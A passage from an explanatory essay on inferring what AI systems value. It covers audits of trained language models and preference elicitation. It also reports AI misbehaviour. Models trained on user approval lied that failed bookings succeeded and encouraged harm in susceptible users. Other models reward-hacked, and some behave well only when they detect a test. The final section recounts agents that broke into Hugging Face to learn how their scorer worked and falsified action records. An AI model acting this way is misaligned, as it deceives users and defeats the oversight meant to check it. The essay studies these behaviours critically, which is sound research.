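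When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. In the booking task, for example, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the emotional-support task susceptible. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged them in harmful behaviour, while still treating the others appropriately.

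A simplified case shows why training on user approval favours giving harmful answers only to the users who approve of them. Suppose 2 per cent of users approve only of the harmful answer and the rest approve only of the appropriate one. Giving everyone the appropriate answer earns approval 98 per cent of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn it every time. The same ability to tailor answers would be helpful if people approved only of what was good for them.

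The problem was also hard to detect. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on those tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more in some tasks. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

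The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update more plausible, because it shows that training on approval can by itself make a model more sycophantic. But Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the results don't show how often real users do so. The models were also small ones from 2024, although larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

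### Whether deployed systems act on uncertainty about goals

Such systems could in principle act more cautiously if they kept a posterior over users' goals. A feed could treat a reply as weak evidence until other signals showed whether the user was arguing, and an assistant could ask whether someone wanted encouragement or criticism. It remains unclear whether any deployed system keeps such a posterior and acts more cautiously because of it.

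The mechanisms that X, Meta and OpenAI describe differ from inferring values under an uncertain reward. X's model estimates how likely a user is to take an action, not what she wants. Even a near-certain prediction that she will reply would not show whether she wants to see the post. Meta adds a prediction of what users would say in a survey, and OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. Pessimistic reward models would come closer, but the evidence for them comes from experiments rather than deployed products.

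This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, since companies publish little about how their products work. A company could test whether its product qualifies by comparing two versions that differ only in whether they use an estimate of uncertainty, and reporting whether the version that uses it asks more questions or takes fewer risks when a user's goals are unclear. Showing only that the product estimates uncertainty would not be enough.

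## Audits that infer what a trained language model values

Researchers also apply inverse reinforcement learning to trained language models, treating a model's answers as demonstrations and looking for a reward function that would explain them. Developers choose the reward signals used in training, but they can't be sure what objective a model has learned. For example, OpenAI chose the signals behind the GPT-4o update and still released a model that flattered its users.

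To check an inference like this, researchers need a model whose training reward they know. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language by rewarding answers that a classifier rated as harmless. They then fitted a single reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic answers above the original models' toxic ones. On 500 test sentences, the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had sorted the answers by toxicity before the inference began, so the method was already given the distinction it was meant to discover.

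They also retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. In the smaller model, this reduced the probability of a toxic answer from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while the original reward reduced it to 6.7 per cent. The larger model is a weaker test, because the original reward only reduced the probability from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent.

Eight of the reward functions that Joselowitz and colleagues fitted to the smaller model were similarly accurate but gave different scores. Some mainly punished toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this as a strength, because each function could represent a different human preference. That seems doubtful, since all eight came from successive stages of one training run on the same data. The functions also don't come with probabilities, so an auditor can't tell how much to trust each one.

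### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a posterior instead. It again starts with a baseline model and a version trained against a toxicity classifier. Both models continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives the auditor pairs of answers. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the auditor infers the weights. The features here are numbers that the language model uses internally to represent the text.

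Each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The Bradley–Terry rule gives the probability of each pair, with the trained model's answer as the preferred one.

Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a variational method that fits a separate mean and variance to each weight. They divide the pairs into five equal batches and use the posterior after each batch as the prior for the next.

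In the second stage, the auditor checks where the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues insert irrelevant keywords to see whether this makes the answers' rewards more uncertain. They also compare the variance of each answer's reward with the answer's distance from the training data.

In the optional third stage, the auditor retrains the baseline model on the posterior's mean reward and compares that run with one trained on the original classifier. If the two runs go similarly, Bou and colleagues count the audit as a success.

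The experiments used seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and larger models generally gave better results on toxicity. They also tested the method on helpfulness, with another reward model supplying the true reward. The table compares two Llama models. Pairwise accuracy is how often the inferred reward ranks the trained model's answer above the baseline's, so guessing would score 0.5. The last row gives the log-determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A lower number means a narrower posterior.

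| | Toxicity, 1 billion | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

A model eight times larger improved accuracy on helpfulness by less than half a percentage point. Part of the difficulty may be that a weighted sum of fixed features is too simple to describe helpfulness. Bou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for complex behaviour in general.

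The toxicity results may reflect more than toxicity. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the baseline models gave toxic answers at most about 26 per cent of the time. If the audit's pairs were similar, a reward that detected only clear toxicity would rank those pairs correctly and the rest at chance, for an accuracy of about 63 per cent. To do better than that, the inferred reward must also have used milder differences in toxicity, or other habits that the model picked up in training. Preferences that the two models share would hardly show up, so the method infers what the extra training changed, which is only part of what a model values.

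### What the uncertainty detects

One advantage of keeping a posterior over the reward is that its variance helped find answers with inserted keywords. Given one answer with keywords and one without, the variance was higher for the one with keywords about 87 per cent of the time. The posterior's mean reward identified the right answer between 63 and 71 per cent of the time, and a standard toxicity score did little better than chance.

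Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and distance from the training data. But the formula for the reward makes a strong correlation likely. The features are scaled so that their average over the training data is zero, and the variance of an answer's reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …

where σ₁² is the variance of the first weight and φ₁ is the answer's first feature. An answer twice as far from the average in the same direction therefore has four times the variance, whether or not the inferred reward is right. Suppose someone swapped the two answers in every pair. The auditor would infer exactly the opposite reward, with the same variances and the same correlation.

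The variance is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar answers, but like Yu and colleagues' penalty on unusual answers, it could miss a shortcut that was common in the training data.

### Why a shrinking posterior proves little

The posterior narrows steadily as the auditor works through the five batches. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, and say that a widening posterior would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward. However, in their model the posterior narrows even when every candidate reward is wrong.

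At the best variational fit, each batch changes the variance of a weight as follows:

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + α² × Σ d² × E[p(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the pairs in the batch. For each pair, d is the difference between the two answers on that weight's feature, and p is the predicted probability that the trained model's answer is preferred, averaged over the posterior. The constant α acts as the rationality coefficient. Every term added on the right is zero or positive, so the variance can't rise, however badly the reward explains the answers. If the posterior did widen, the optimiser probably hadn't found the best fit.

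For example, suppose a model has learned to avoid insults, but the auditor's only feature is answer length, and the polite answer is longer in three pairs out of four. With α = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the inferred weight on length after 100 such pairs is about 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which falls to 0.07 after 1,000 pairs. The auditor becomes almost certain that the model values length, for the same reason that the machine became certain of the wrong reward when the driver thought the short road was closed. The inferred reward predicts 75 per cent of pairs correctly, about as many as in the real audit, and its probabilities are well calibrated.

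Bou and colleagues' comparison shows that the width of the posterior is a poor guide to accuracy. When they fitted the one-billion-parameter model in one round instead of five, the posterior was much wider, with a log-determinant of −196 instead of −897, but pairwise accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.760 compared with 0.752. The five-round version was better at classifying single answers.

If the single-round and five-round versions used the same pairs, exact Bayesian inference would have given them the same posterior, because the order and grouping of evidence don't affect it. The gap would then come from the approximation, which ran for five times as many optimisation steps with five rounds. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the posterior narrowed because the five rounds supplied more data, as it would have for a false reward.

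The fall of 701 in the log-determinant is also smaller than it sounds. This model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so a typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16 per cent. The eight-billion-parameter model has 4,096 weights, so its log-determinant is lower even though its typical weight has a slightly larger variance (0.73 compared with 0.65).

The retraining stage is better evidence. A model trained to write longer answers wouldn't become much politer, so retraining would probably expose the mistake in the example. In the real audit, the reward from the first batch led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" and drifting off topic. With the rewards from later batches, it wrote fluent answers, and toxicity fell about as much as under the original classifier.

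Bou and colleagues conclude that the posterior must narrow before anyone trains on it. But the retraining used only the posterior's mean, so its width had no direct effect. The later rewards probably worked better because they drew on more pairs. An auditor of a real model wouldn't have the original reward to compare with, but could check whether the retrained model behaves like the audited one on prompts unlike those used for the inference.

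### Asking a model what it prefers

An auditor can ask a model to choose between outcomes instead of inferring a reward from its ordinary answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, requiring it to reply "A" or "B". The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose the most informative ones to ask about.

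They then fitted a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome. Each time the model compares outcomes x and y, the method assumes that it draws a value for each from these Gaussians and picks the higher one. This gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean one point higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

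The variance describes inconsistency in the model's choices rather than the auditor's uncertainty, so this isn't a posterior over the model's values, although it looks like one. Asking more questions wouldn't remove that inconsistency, just as adding more raters couldn't remove the disagreement over blunt and gentle feedback. A cautious machine that treated σ² as a lack of evidence could keep asking forever without reducing it. To express the auditor's uncertainty, the method would need a distribution over possible values of μ and σ².

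Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In one test, they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and reported cases in which models valued themselves above people.

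A model's choices may also depend on how the question is presented. It might favour whichever option comes first, or answer differently when asked what it would do rather than what it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing matters, and they ask each question in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always says "A" appears indifferent between the outcomes. They also report that larger models answer more consistently when the same comparison is presented in different ways.

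The small number of cycles is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, since arbitrary answers would produce many more. It is weaker evidence that the model has a single set of values. Suppose a model chooses x every time x comes first, and 40 per cent of the time when x comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses x 70 per cent of the time, which the method treats as a mild, noisy preference for x, although the order has a large effect. A model could also give one consistent ranking under one wording and a different one under another. Researchers can test for this by fitting the utilities separately for each wording. Even if the rankings matched, they would describe what the model says it prefers, and the model might act differently.

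### Models that recognise a test

All these audits assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when that assumption is false. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being in a test. The signal could be as simple as the style of the prompts, and the model needn't intend to deceive anyone.

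A test cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about a model's objective if every possible result is equally probable under both. Suppose one hypothesis is that the model is always polite, and the other is that it is polite only when it detects a test. If the model always detects the test, it passes every time under either hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the hypotheses are then the same after a thousand tests, as they were for the commuter's two candidate rewards before the council rerouted the path. Santos-Grueiro's theorem states that, under certain assumptions about what a model can do and what the evaluator can see, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can only narrow the possibilities to a group of hypotheses that those tests cannot tell apart.

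To show that the problem can arise in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently in different contexts. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test, but not when the prompt conveyed the same purpose implicitly. Because he trained the model to do this, the experiment shows that such models are possible but not how common they are.

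How much the argument matters in practice depends on how reliably a model can recognise a test. Suppose the second model fails to recognise 1 per cent of tests and is always rude when this happens. It would then have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests, so a clean record would be fairly strong evidence that the audited model is not of this kind. Auditors can therefore learn more by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find real failures and measure how well a model behaves under the conditions tested. He argues that ruling out the remaining hypotheses would require other evidence, such as information about what happens inside the model.

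### Inferring motive from the records of an attack

Investigators sometimes have a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from another safety group investigate on its premises for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why about 700 agents took part.

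The investigators mainly considered whether the agents wanted solutions to their tasks or wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. The break-in hardly distinguishes these motives, because the agents could have hoped to find either kind of information at Hugging Face.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons:

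| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and as finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

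Other evidence supports this conclusion. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so searching for legitimate solutions would have made little sense. They had also worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

That belief was false, since OpenAI ran no such check and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An auditor who saw only their actions and assumed they knew how the scoring worked would have had to invent some other goal to explain the attack. The driver who thought the short road was closed posed the same problem, but here the agents' written reasoning revealed the false belief.

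Written reasoning can be misleading too. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the reasoning may still leave out some of what influenced them.

The labels are a weaker point because METR didn't have time to check them closely, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. Many agents sought records of other attempts, which might have contained solutions or revealed how the scorer worked, so METR considers the two main motives hard to separate. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. For example,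 they couldn't tell new agents that nobody would check their transcripts and see whether those agents still attacked.

The 60 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of how many of the 100 agents had that main motive, not the probability that METR's explanation is correct. It doesn't include the investigators' uncertainty about the labels.
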